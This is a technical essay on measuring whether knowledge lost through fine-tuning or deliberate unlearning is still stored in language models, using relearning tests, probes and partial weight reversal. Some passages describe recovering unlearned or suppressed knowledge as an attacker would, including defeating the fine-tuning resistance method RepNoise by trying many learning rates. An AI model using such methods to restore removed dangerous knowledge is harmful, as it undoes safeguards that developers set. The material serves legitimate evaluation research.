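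A last set of questions should cover general knowledge, to show how retraining affected the rest of the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) separates the knowledge targeted for removal from other knowledge in the same field and from unrelated text. If retraining raises scores in all three areas, the further training had probably damaged the model's general ability to answer questions. If retraining lowers the general knowledge score, it is itself doing damage, which may be why some lost answers fail to return.

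### A hundred thousand invented people

Zheng and colleagues designed their invented biographies so that they would know exactly what the model had learned and when. They made up 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. A network that started from random weights read about 100,000 of them. It then trained on questions such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" These questions concerned people it had already read about, so they taught it to use facts that it had, and added no new ones. (The paper's main text suggests that the questions covered all 100,000 people, while an appendix gives 50,000.)

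The next task consisted of questions and answers about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Those steps covered 7,200 questions (48 per step), or 6% of the new material.

Zheng and colleagues then ran a relearning test on copies of the model from every stage of training. They retrained each copy with one pass over half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, which covered different facts. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%. The copy from the end of training on the new task, after 62,500 steps, recovered to 96%.

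Guessing can't explain these scores. The biographies use 67,200 possible birthdays, 300 universities and 100 majors, and the researchers drew each person's details at random. Only the city of work depends on the employer, and the model would have to know the employer to infer the city. Copies of the model from early in pretraining serve as a control, because they had not yet learned the biographies.

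The 10% and the 96% come from different measures. Zheng and colleagues measured the fall by the average probability of the first correct token, and the recovery by the share of answers with every token right. The first token is often easier to get right, since 115 of the 300 universities begin with "University of". But the mismatch doesn't seem to exaggerate the recovery. Elsewhere the paper reports 11% for the old questions at the end of the new task, apparently using the stricter measure, which is its default, so the recovery on that measure would be from 11% to 96%.

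The retraining was brief only compared with the original training. Retraining on half of the old questions would take between 3,000 and 6,000 steps at 48 questions per step, far more than the 150 steps that damaged the model's answers. So although the experiment is strong evidence that the facts survived, it doesn't show that a handful of examples would have been enough to restore them.

The same retraining brought earlier copies to almost 100%, so the missing 4% at the end probably includes some facts that the long training eroded. Zheng and colleagues' formal definition counts knowledge as retained only if the loss on the old task returns exactly to its former value. Few real models would meet that condition, so a team needs to decide in advance how close to complete a recovery must be.

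They also found the effect in a series of five tasks and when each new question asked for two facts at once. It was weak when a new task involved only 20 or 200 people. Lower learning rates delayed the collapse, which came after about 1,000 steps at the lowest rate they report for their usual optimiser. This delay makes it unlikely that the cause was simply an unstable start to training.

### What the model lost in 150 steps

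The old and new questions have the same wording, so a change of format can't explain the fall. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to a loss of task alignment, not of knowledge. In their account, the first 150 steps undo the alignment that the model learned with the old questions. During the remaining steps, the model learns the new people's details along with a different alignment that doesn't work for the old people. One possible reason is that the new answers weren't in the model's weights, so training on them may have taught it to answer without drawing on the biographies it had read.

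Part of the evidence is a map of how the loss changes with the weights. At the start of training on the new task, the weight changes that reduce the loss on the new questions also sharply increase the loss on the old ones.

They also compare the directions in which the weights moved at different stages. For each weight matrix, they subtract the weights at the start of a stage from those at the end, find the main directions of the change, and calculate the angle between one stage's directions and the space spanned by another's. An average angle near 0° means both stages changed the weights in nearly the same space, and one near 90° means they changed them in almost unrelated spaces.

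The first 150 training steps on the new task moved the weights in nearly the same space as training on the old questions had. Later steps moved them in a different space, especially in the bottom layers (those nearest the input) and the input embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the network). Zheng and colleagues conclude that the first steps undid the old alignment and that the bottom layers are crucial to it.

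The angles fit this account but can't establish it, because they show which space a change lies in but not whether it continues or reverses the earlier change. The angle would be 0° whether the second stage had repeated the first exactly or reversed it. The evidence that the early steps undid something useful is the rise in the loss and the success of the retraining.

The proposed remedy is to freeze the bottom layers, leaving their weights unchanged during training on the new task. The table gives accuracy after that training.

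| Training on the new task | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Bottom 8 layers frozen | 39.7% | 99.9% |
| Bottom 7 layers frozen, early stop | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 20% of the old questions | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 50% of the old questions | 80.6% | 99.9% |

"Early stop" means training ended once accuracy on the new questions passed 99%. The best of the other methods that used no old data reached 22.6% on the old questions while still learning the new ones to that level. Freezing takes few resources and plainly helps, but the model still gets more than half of the old questions wrong. A team that has some old questions would do better to replay them, or to retrain on them afterwards and check that the model can still do the new task.

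How many layers to freeze also depends on the task. When Zheng and colleagues taught a model a series of corrected facts, freezing one layer after the first batch raised the success rate from 62% to 71%, but freezing six layers throughout lowered it to 51%, because fewer layers could learn the new facts. On a series of varied tasks such as code completion and mathematics, which were closer to what the model had seen before, freezing three layers throughout raised the average score from 47 to 53.

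### Why skills are different

Zheng and colleagues restored a model's safe behaviour with ten examples. Its safety training may have survived, but refusing harmful requests is so simple that ten examples might teach it to a model that had never refused anything. Checking this would require giving the same ten examples to a comparable model without safety training. The test would also need to include harmless requests, because a model that had learned to refuse everything would pass a test made only of harmful ones.

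The birthday argument works because one birthday doesn't help to predict another. But most skills follow rules, which a model can learn from training examples just as it can from worked examples in a prompt. Suppose a model can no longer convert recipes to metric units. Retraining it on fifty conversions will teach it how many grams are in an ounce, even if none of them come from the test recipes. If it then converts the test recipes correctly, it may have recovered the old skill or learned it again from scratch.

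Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, wanted a model that behaves like a beginner in Python, so that human students could practise teaching it. They first trained the model towards wrong answers on multiple-choice programming questions, which lowered its accuracy from about 85% to below 50% in the stronger versions. Then they trained it on the original questions with the right answers, and accuracy partly recovered. They take this as a sign that the model had not completely erased the knowledge. But the retraining could have taught the model the right answers afresh, and it could also have taught concepts that helped with questions outside the training set. The experiment works for teaching practice either way, but it can't show whether the knowledge was still stored.

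With skills, the speed of recovery is more informative than recovery itself. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them and learned them again. Relearning took less time than learning had, so something must have remained of lists he couldn't recall. He called the difference savings. For a language model, a team can calculate

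$$\text{savings} = \frac{T_{\text{naive}} - T_{\text{new}}}{T_{\text{naive}}},$$

where $T_{\text{new}}$ is the number of steps that the new model needs to reach a set score, and $T_{\text{naive}}$ is the number needed by a model that never had the skill. If the naive model takes 2,000 steps to reach 80% and the new model takes 300, the savings are 85%.

Ebbinghaus could compare relearning with his own first attempt, but a developer usually can't, because a model picks up skills such as unit conversion somewhere in a vast pretraining run and nobody knows how many steps each one took. For the same reason, it is hard to find a comparison model that hasn't already learned the skill. Getting one is easiest with artificial material, such as the invented grammar in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, because researchers can train a second model that has never seen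 it.

Another option is to invent a skill of similar difficulty and teach it to the same new model. If the lost skill is converting ounces to grams, the team could make up a unit, define it as 37 grams and count the training steps the model needs to learn to convert it. Both measurements start from the same weights, so the comparison isn't distorted if the model has become slower to train in general. But the invented skill may be harder or easier for reasons unrelated to memory. The team should therefore try several invented skills, and treat the lost skill's return as evidence that it was still stored only if the model relearns it much faster than it learns them.

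Even a real gain in relearning speed may come from related knowledge. A model that has lost Portuguese will relearn it faster if it can still use Spanish, but Spanish would also help a model that had never learned Portuguese. The naive model should therefore have the same related skills, which makes a suitable one even harder to find.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses relearning speed for the opposite purpose. It measures how quickly a model relearns data that developers tried to make it forget, and counts a longer delay as better forgetting. Deeb and Roger object that such measures lack a reliable baseline, so it is unclear whether recovery in, for example, 500 steps means that the information was hidden or gone. Some unlearning methods also slow down fine-tuning on purpose, so a model could take a long time to relearn the data even if it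 still contained all of the information.

### Evidence from deliberate forgetting

The most demanding relearning tests come from research on unlearning, the attempt to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Developers want to know that nobody can bring the knowledge back, so researchers act as an attacker who has the model's weights and some of the removed facts.

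Deeb and Roger begin by defining what it would mean to remove a fact. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, and a model had trained on texts with that date. If unlearning had fully removed the fact, its final weights would not differ in any predictable way from those of the real model. In the language of information theory,

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

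where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training, $U$ the unlearning process and $I$ the mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. This definition of storage is very broad. It would count a trace in the weights that no existing method could turn into an answer.

Nobody can measure this quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with the relearning test. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn several sets of questions, retrained it on four fifths of each set and tested it on the rest. One unlearning method pushed the model away from the correct text, another disturbed its hidden states on the chosen topics, and a third trained it on wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, they report recovery of at least 88% when the unlearning did little harm to the model's other knowledge.

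That figure is the accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining, divided by the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining. The comparison with the original is sensible, but the ratio gives credit for guesses. Suppose the original scores 90% after retraining, the unlearned model 80% and a model that never knew the facts 30%. The ratio is $80/90$, or 89%. Subtracting the naive model's score from both gives

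$$\frac{80 - 30}{90 - 30} \approx 83\%.$$

The correction matters more when few lost answers have returned. If the unlearned model scored only 30%, the ratio would be 33% even though none had returned.

Deeb and Roger got one of their less expected results when they taught a model random birthdays by fine-tuning, made it unlearn them and then retrained it on some of them. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31% at best after the same retraining, so very little had returned. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If they are right, facts that a company taught its model through earlier fine-tuning may be easier to erase than facts from pretraining. But they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, and with the third method most of the birthdays returned.

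They also built a model in which they knew the facts were still stored. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze that half and trained the other half to suppress some of the birthdays while keeping the rest. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. Retraining recovered most of the hidden facts but not all, even though the suppression had not changed the layers that held them.

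Even a model that has collapsed after further training can still contain a lot of knowledge. Deeb and Roger made the unlearning so strong that accuracy on the material they wanted to keep fell to 25%, the level of chance, but retraining still restored much of the model's knowledge of historical years.

A developer can't use these results to estimate how much of an accidental loss is recoverable. Unlearning treats all the chosen facts in the same way, so retraining on some of them may reverse a single change that affects the rest. Ordinary further training may instead cause many small, separate kinds of damage. Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail if a method hides each fact in a different part of the model, because retraining on one fact would then not help recover the others.

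The result can also depend on how many training settings the testers try. Deeb and Roger tested a model that other researchers had treated with RepNoise, a method meant to make a model resist fine-tuning by adding noise to its hidden states on harmful material. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much as they got by fine-tuning the untreated original. A team that tried only one learning rate might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

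Knowledge removed by more recent unlearning methods is harder to relearn. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, tried to remove 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and World War II, from two models. They then retrained each model on a few paragraphs about the concept and tested it on multiple-choice questions with four options. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy returned to 70–76% after earlier unlearning methods. It reached only 35% after a method that also edits the embeddings of words related to the concept.

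The higher figures are harder to interpret than Deeb and Roger's, because a paragraph about Harry Potter can help a model with other questions about Harry Potter. The low figure is clearer, because the model did little better than guess even with this help. The method also edits the deeper layers, so it may have erased many of the facts. Or it may have left some in place but broken their connection to words such as "Hogwarts", and a few paragraphs might not be enough to rebuild that connection. Longer retraining, with paragraphs that leave out the tested answers, could reveal facts that the short test missed.

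## Reading retained information from hidden states

A team can also look for lost answers without changing the model's weights, by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a particular piece of information from the model's hidden states. Suppose the new model answers "Asia" when asked which continent Paris is in, but a probe reads "Europe" from its hidden states. This suggests that the model still stores the fact but has lost access to it, provided the probe didn't compute the answer itself.

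### Training and testing a probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the state for Paris was (2, 1) and the state for Tokyo was (1, 3). Training the probe might produce the rule "first number minus second, and a positive result means Europe". Paris scores 1 and Tokyo scores −2. The test is whether the rule also works for cities left out of the probe's training. If Munich is (4, 2), it scores 2, and the probe correctly puts it in Europe.

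Real hidden states have thousands of numbers. When a probe has more numbers to work with than cities to learn from, it can nearly always fit the training cities perfectly, even with randomly assigned continents, so its score is informative only on cities it wasn't trained on.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, give a careful example. Their models read "Paris is located in", and the researchers took the hidden state at "Paris" and reduced it to 16 numbers, $z$, which capture the main ways in which the states vary. The probe's probabilities for the continents are

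$$\text{softmax}(Wz + b),$$

where training sets $W$ and $b$, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Mehri and Schütze rotated the test group as in a relearning test, each time training the probe on nine tenths of the places and testing it on the rest. They used only the training places to choose which layer to read. They also gave each continent equal weight in the accuracy score and subtracted what a probe would get by always naming the most common continent.

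Linear probes and recall tests measure different things. Mehri and Schütze gave each answer an arbitrary new label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia, and fine-tuned eleven models on the labels of some places. They then tested whether the models could label other places. Across 70 kinds of fact, the models did best where a probe could accurately read the original answers before fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. The models' recall of the original answers predicted their performance less well. Since a model can recall facts that a linear probe reads badly, a low probe score doesn't show that a fact is missing.

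This kind of probe works for continents because many places share each answer. A probe trained on the capitals of other countries would never have learned to output "Canberra", so for facts like this the probe can instead take the question together with a proposed answer and classify the answer as right or wrong.

### Three ways to compare the models

A team with both models can use a probe in three ways, and a low score means something different in each.

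| Probe | If it reads the lost facts well | If it reads them badly |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old model and applied unchanged to the new one | The information is still there in its old form | The information may be gone, or the new model may represent it differently |
| Trained again on the new model | The information is still there, perhaps in a new form | The information may be gone, or a linear probe may be unable to read its new form |
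| Trained on the old model and applied after mapping the new hidden states back to the old ones | The information is still there, and one linear rule can undo the change in its form | The information may be gone, or the change may be too irregular for one linear rule |

If the probe passes its controls, a high score in any row is evidence that the model still stores the information. If the model answers wrongly anyway, it has probably lost access to that information. The probe can't show what would restore access, or whether any prompt could.

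To map the hidden states back, the team runs the same items through both models and looks for the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W h_{\text{new}}(x) + b - h_{\text{old}}(x) \rVert^2,$$

the average squared distance between the mapped new state and the old state for an item $x$. It then applies the mapping to other items and reads the result with the old probe.

A linear mapping followed by a linear probe is itself a linear probe on the new states, so it can't find anything that the best retrained linear probe would miss. Unlike retraining, though, fitting the mapping doesn't require labeled items. But the old states contain the old model's answers, so the mapping can learn some of them. If the training items include many French towns, it may learn to turn any French-looking name into a state that means "Europe". Mapping therefore needs the same controls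 as retraining the probe.

In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) used all three approaches on image classifiers, not language models. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise five kinds of picture and then another five. Ordinary fine-tuning on the second group lowered its accuracy on the first from 93% to 67%. Probes trained on the hidden states from before fine-tuning also did worse on the states from after it, but mapping the new states back to the old ones restored most of the probes' accuracy.

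Recovery was complete only when the training method made the network imitate its earlier outputs. With that method, accuracy on the first group had fallen by only half a point, so there was less to recover. When the researchers taught a network ten tasks in a row by ordinary fine-tuning, the mapping recovered less as the number of tasks grew. Some of the information had either disappeared or changed in a way no linear mapping could undo.

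They also broke the old hidden states down into recurring visual patterns and trained classifiers to detect each pattern from the new states. They counted a pattern as lost only if its classifier had an F1 score of zero, and no pattern met that criterion. This is a very weak test, because a classifier that answers "present" for every picture scores above zero if any picture contains the pattern. Such a classifier would score no better than chance on balanced accuracy, which declined over the ten tasks under ordinary fine-tuning.

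### Did the probe find the answer or learn it?

A probe can memorise that Paris is in Europe from a hidden state that only identifies the word "Paris". The probe would then score well even if the model contained no information about continents.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. The model can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

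| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform about equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any set of tags, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo.

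Hewitt and Liang also probed a version of ELMo in which the layers that combine words with their context had random weights. The linear probe scored 96.3% on this version and 96.6% on the second layer of the trained model, so accuracy alone gives little evidence that the trained layer had learned anything about parts of speech. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained version and 31.4 for the trained layer, which suggests that the probe relied more on recognising individual words with the untrained version.

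*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74% on a control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real one. That small gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments point to the opposite conclusion.

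Testing the probe on facts it wasn't trained on addresses memorisation more directly. Hewitt and Liang's probes could score well on random tags only because most of the words in the test also appeared in training. A probe that wasn't trained on Munich can't have memorised its continent, though it might infer it from the German-looking name. A team can check for this by testing the probe on invented towns with German-looking names. If the probe places them in Europe as confidently as it places Munich, it is probably relying on the spelling.

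A good control tests for the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

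### Comparing with a model that never learned the facts

Probes on a large language model easily outscore probes on an untrained network. A much stricter baseline is a model that had the same training except for the facts in question. Such a model may have learned enough from German names for a probe to place Munich in Europe, so the tested model's probe score is evidence of memory only to the extent that it exceeds the baseline's score.

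Training a language model from scratch without the relevant data is usually too expensive, but Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) did this for image classifiers in *Erased, but Not Gone*. They studied networks trained to forget one class of picture, and trained ten other networks from scratch without that class. Judged by their outputs, the networks produced by five of the forgetting methods had forgotten the class. They recognised almost none of its pictures but still classified about 97% or more of the others correctly.

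Yong and colleagues found that networks made to forget a set of pictures differed internally from networks retrained without those pictures. They compared the networks' hidden states on the forgotten pictures using a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. The ten retrained networks had an average similarity of 0.80 to one another, while the five made to forget scored between 0.09 and 0.63 against the retrained ones. The researchers report that linear probes also support their view that outputs exaggerate forgetting.

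But a network can differ from the retrained ones without remembering the class. The least similar of the five networks, with a similarity of 0.09, never relearned the class when the researchers trained it on five of the forgotten pictures. Two others, with similarities of 0.60 and 0.63, usually relearned it sooner than the retrained networks did. A team looking for retained knowledge should compare what probes can read from the two models rather than rely on a general measure of similarity.

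### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe can also find information that has no influence on the model's answers. To check for influence, researchers can alter the information and see whether the answer changes. For example, they can shift the hidden state for Paris in the direction that the probe associates with Asia. If the model then says that Paris is in Asia, the later layers respond to that direction. If the answer stays the same, the model may not use the information, or the shift may have been too small or in the wrong layer.

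The same method can test whether a fact is lost in the model that answers "Sydney" to a direct question but completes an encyclopedia passage with "Canberra". A team could copy the hidden state at "Australia" from the passage into the direct question. If the model now answers "Canberra", it had computed something while reading the passage that it did not compute from the direct question. The passage must not mention Canberra before that point, and copying the state from a passage about another country should not have the same effect. Adding a direction that makes "Canberra" more likely would not show that the model retained the fact, because the direction would supply the answer.

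### Hidden knowledge in a single model

A model that has lost nothing may also know more than it expresses. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this with roughly 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. They collected 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and had another language model mark them. If the correct answer from their database wasn't among the 1,000, they added it.

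They then paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and measured how often a given scoring method preferred the correct one. For a question $q$, the score is

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbf{1}\{S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\},$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, $a$ a correct answer, $\tilde{a}$ an incorrect one and $S$ the scoring method. Random scores would give about 0.5.

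Gekhman and colleagues measured expressed knowledge with three methods that use only the model's token probabilities, and took the best result. Two measure how likely the model is to write the answer, one of them adjusting for length. The third measures how likely it is to write "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. To measure internal knowledge, they trained a linear probe to predict from the hidden states whether an answer is correct. They took its training examples from separate questions that the model answered correctly, so the probe could learn to recognize right answers without seeing the facts in the test.

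One question was who makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, giving eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, and its probabilities ranked only three of the pairs correctly. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

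The probe beat every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, its score was 40% higher than the best external method's, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These are relative differences, so a rise in $K$ from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40%, and the average doesn't mean that 40% of what the models knew was hidden.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first although the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. This weakens the inference that a model has lost a fact if repeated sampling never produces it. Such hidden knowledge is also hard to use. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only to 23.7%, from 21.2% for the model's single most likely answer. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answers that the models had never produced to the sampled ones.

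Part of the gap might come from how the answers are written. All the correct answers in the probe's training data matched the database's spelling exactly, while the incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature. The probe could therefore have learned to favour cleanly written names, which would include the correct answers that the researchers added to the test. Adding wrong names from the same database to the test would show how much of the gap this explains. Even without this problem, the probe would test whether the model can recognise a correct answer rather than whether it can recall one.

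Gekhman and colleagues compare two readings of one model, not an old model with a new one, so the 40% gap doesn't estimate forgetting. To measure forgetting, a team would have to take both readings from the old and new models, using the same candidate answers. Suppose the probe's score falls from 0.80 to 0.78 after further training, while the best external score falls from 0.70 to 0.50. The probe can still read almost all the knowledge it could before, but the model expresses much less of it. If both scores fall to 0.50, the probe no longer gives any evidence that the facts are stored.

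### Fast suppression and slow loss

To find out when a model stops using something and when it stops representing it, researchers need to know exactly what it learned. The artificial grammar in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* makes this possible. In the main experiment, the grammar has 24 symbols. Each sequence starts as one symbol and doubles in length at each of four levels, ending with 16 symbols. At each level, any of six pairs can replace a given symbol from the level above. No pair can replace two different symbols, so each sequence has only one possible derivation.

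A small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, learned this grammar by predicting the next token. The researchers then deleted half of the grammar's rules, leaving three pairs for each symbol, and fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only the remaining rules. They didn't explicitly penalise the model for using the deleted rules.

At each checkpoint, they had the model write 8,192 sequences and counted how often it used deleted rules. The share fell from about half to almost zero, starting with the lowest level of the grammar. The time this took at level $\ell$ was roughly proportional to $m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2}$, where $m_{\text{keep}}$ is the number of rules kept for each symbol. With three rules kept, the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one.

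To see whether the model still understood the deleted rules, the researchers took a sequence $x$ and replaced one of its pairs with a deleted pair that stood for the same symbol. They call the changed sequence $Rx$. They then compared the hidden states for the two sequences, using

$$q^R = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,R}\big[\hat{h}(x)\cdot\hat{h}(Rx)\big],$$

where $d$ is the number of values in a hidden state, $\hat{h}$ is the hidden state after each value has been rescaled to a common range, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many sequences and replacements. If $q^R$ is close to 1, the model represents a deleted pair in much the same way as a pair it still uses. A model that represented every sequence identically would also score 1, so the researchers measured the similarity when a replacement did change the symbol, and used that lower value as a reference.

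The score stayed close to 1 after the model had stopped writing the deleted pairs, and it started to fall only after orders of magnitude more training steps. Linear probes showed the same pattern. The researchers retrained the probes at every checkpoint on sequences without deleted pairs, so that the probes couldn't learn the deleted rules themselves, and then tested them on sequences that contained one deleted pair.

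A fall in either measure doesn't prove that the information is gone, because the model might represent deleted pairs in a new form that a probe trained on them could read. But the model also got worse at using deleted pairs earlier in a sequence to predict what came next, at about the same time as $q^R$ declined.

The researchers also prompted the model with first halves of sequences that contained deleted pairs. Between suppression and loss, the model usually interpreted the first half correctly but almost always continued with the rules it had kept. Prompting a model with its old material may therefore fail to restore a behaviour even when the information behind it is intact.

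### Why the two changes take different amounts of time

The explanation in *Two Timescales* is that the new data consistently push the model away from using the deleted rules, while the representations decay because random variation between training batches slowly moves the weights. With the optimiser Adam, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$. Over $t$ steps, the weight moves about $\eta t$ if the steps all point the same way, but only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ if they point in random directions. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ in the first case and $1/\eta^2$ in the second.

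The results at three learning rates fit this prediction. If a team cut the learning rate to a third, suppressing the old behaviour would take three times as long, but the representations would take nine times as long to decay. By the time the old behaviour was suppressed, the representations would be only a third as far towards being lost as they would have been at the original rate.

In another test, the researchers changed the training so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The representations decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression of those tokens wasn't the cause. Pulling the weights back towards their original values delayed or prevented the decay. Strong enough weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero, made the representations decay sooner.

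### When suppressed rules become harder to relearn

The researchers also took models from different stages of fine-tuning, retrained them on the full grammar, and measured how long they took to relearn the deleted rules. Models taken after the rules were suppressed but before they were lost relearned those on the upper three levels faster than a network with random weights could learn them. After the representations had decayed, only the top-level rules were still faster to relearn, and rules on the lower three levels took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch.

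Relearning slowed even before the representations changed, because further fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less likely. At the bottom level, relearning always took longer than learning from scratch, even when a probe could still read the symbols almost perfectly. Slow relearning can therefore mean that training has suppressed a skill more strongly, and a team that measured only savings in relearning time might wrongly conclude that the skill was gone. These times come from a single run, so the exact values are less reliable than the pattern.

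The same separation appeared with natural language. The researchers trained a 34-million-parameter model on documents that switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps. To test whether it still understood French, they compared its hidden states for ordinary French sentences with those for the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two sets of hidden states became much more alike only after about 100 steps, which suggests that the model was losing its ability to understand French sentences.

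When the researchers brought back the bilingual text at step 100, the model recovered its French almost immediately, but when they waited until step 1,000, it took nearly as long as a model that had learned only English. They found similar patterns when they removed English instead and when they replaced French with Turkish.

Even the slower loss was fast, since 1,000 steps was only 1% of the length of the original training and an ordinary fine-tuning run could easily last longer. Larger models may keep a language for longer, but the evidence is limited. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use only one style of indentation or text formatting in Python, they found a similar separation only in some cases.

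## Undoing part of the weight change

A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model could use it to answer questions. A team that kept the old weights can test this more directly by undoing a small part of the weight change from further training, then repeating the questions the model stopped answering correctly. If the correct answers return, the rest of the new model probably still held the information needed to produce them.

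The obvious danger is that restoring old weights also restores old knowledge. For each weight matrix, the change is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}},$$

and subtracting all of it gives back the old model, which naturally answers its old questions. Facts that the old model never knew are no use as a control here, because the old weights can't supply them. The team needs other controls. It should choose the part to remove without looking at the lost items, or it may pick out the very weights that held them. It should remove other parts of the same size for comparison. And it should test what the new model learned, because an edit that also wipes out the new material may only have rewound the training.

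### A loss that partly reverses itself

Palit and colleagues found which part to remove by studying how new facts hide old ones. They trained a small transformer on invented biographies, like those of Zheng and colleagues, and split the possible answers to each question into two halves. For example, Boston might be in the first half of the cities and Denver in the second. All answers for the 2,000 people in group A came from the first half, and all answers for the 2,000 in group B came from the second. After the model had learned both groups perfectly, they trained it on 500 new people with answers from the second half, without any further training on groups A and B.

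Recall of group A's facts collapsed to 12% within about 50 steps, before the model had learned most of the new facts. It then partly recovered, even though the training data still contained only the new people, and later declined slowly. In a version with the feed-forward layers that ordinary language models have, recall fell to 53%, returned to 93% and then declined to 75%. Recall of group B's facts barely fell during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly without collapsing.

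Learning that strangers come from Denver can't teach a model which people come from Boston, so the facts that returned must have survived the collapse. The wrong answers support this, because even at the lowest point, the model ranked the right answer first among the answers in its own half for 86% of group A's facts. Asked about someone from Boston, the model might answer "Denver", but it still ranked Boston above every other city in the first half.

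### How new facts hide old ones

To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues built an associative memory, a very small network that maps a key (what the question is about) to a value (the answer). The key for fact $i$ is

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is a direction that all keys share and $e_i$ is a random direction belonging to that fact alone. In the biographies, the shared part corresponds to the wording of a question about hometowns and the individual part to the person's name. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common.

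The first weight matrix turns the key into a hidden state, $h_i = W_1 k_i$. A normalization step then scales every hidden state to the same length, as similar steps do in real transformers. A second matrix turns the result into a score for each answer.

When the network trains on a new fact, it changes $W_1$ to reduce that fact's error. This also moves the hidden state of every other fact, in proportion to the overlap between the keys. Random directions are nearly perpendicular when there are many dimensions, so the overlap between any two keys is close to $\alpha$. Each old hidden state $h_a$ therefore moves at the rate

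$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_B,$$

where $\bar{\delta}_B$ is the average error of the new facts, measured at their hidden states.

That average is large only if the errors point the same way. At the start, the network spreads its guesses over both halves of the answers, but all the new answers are in the second half. The errors all push towards the second half, while their pushes towards particular answers within it mostly cancel, so all the old hidden states shift together towards the second half. This shift is also much faster than learning individual facts. In the simulations, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 128 new facts, the shared error moves a hidden state with a weight of 1/2, while a fact's own error has a weight of only 1/128.

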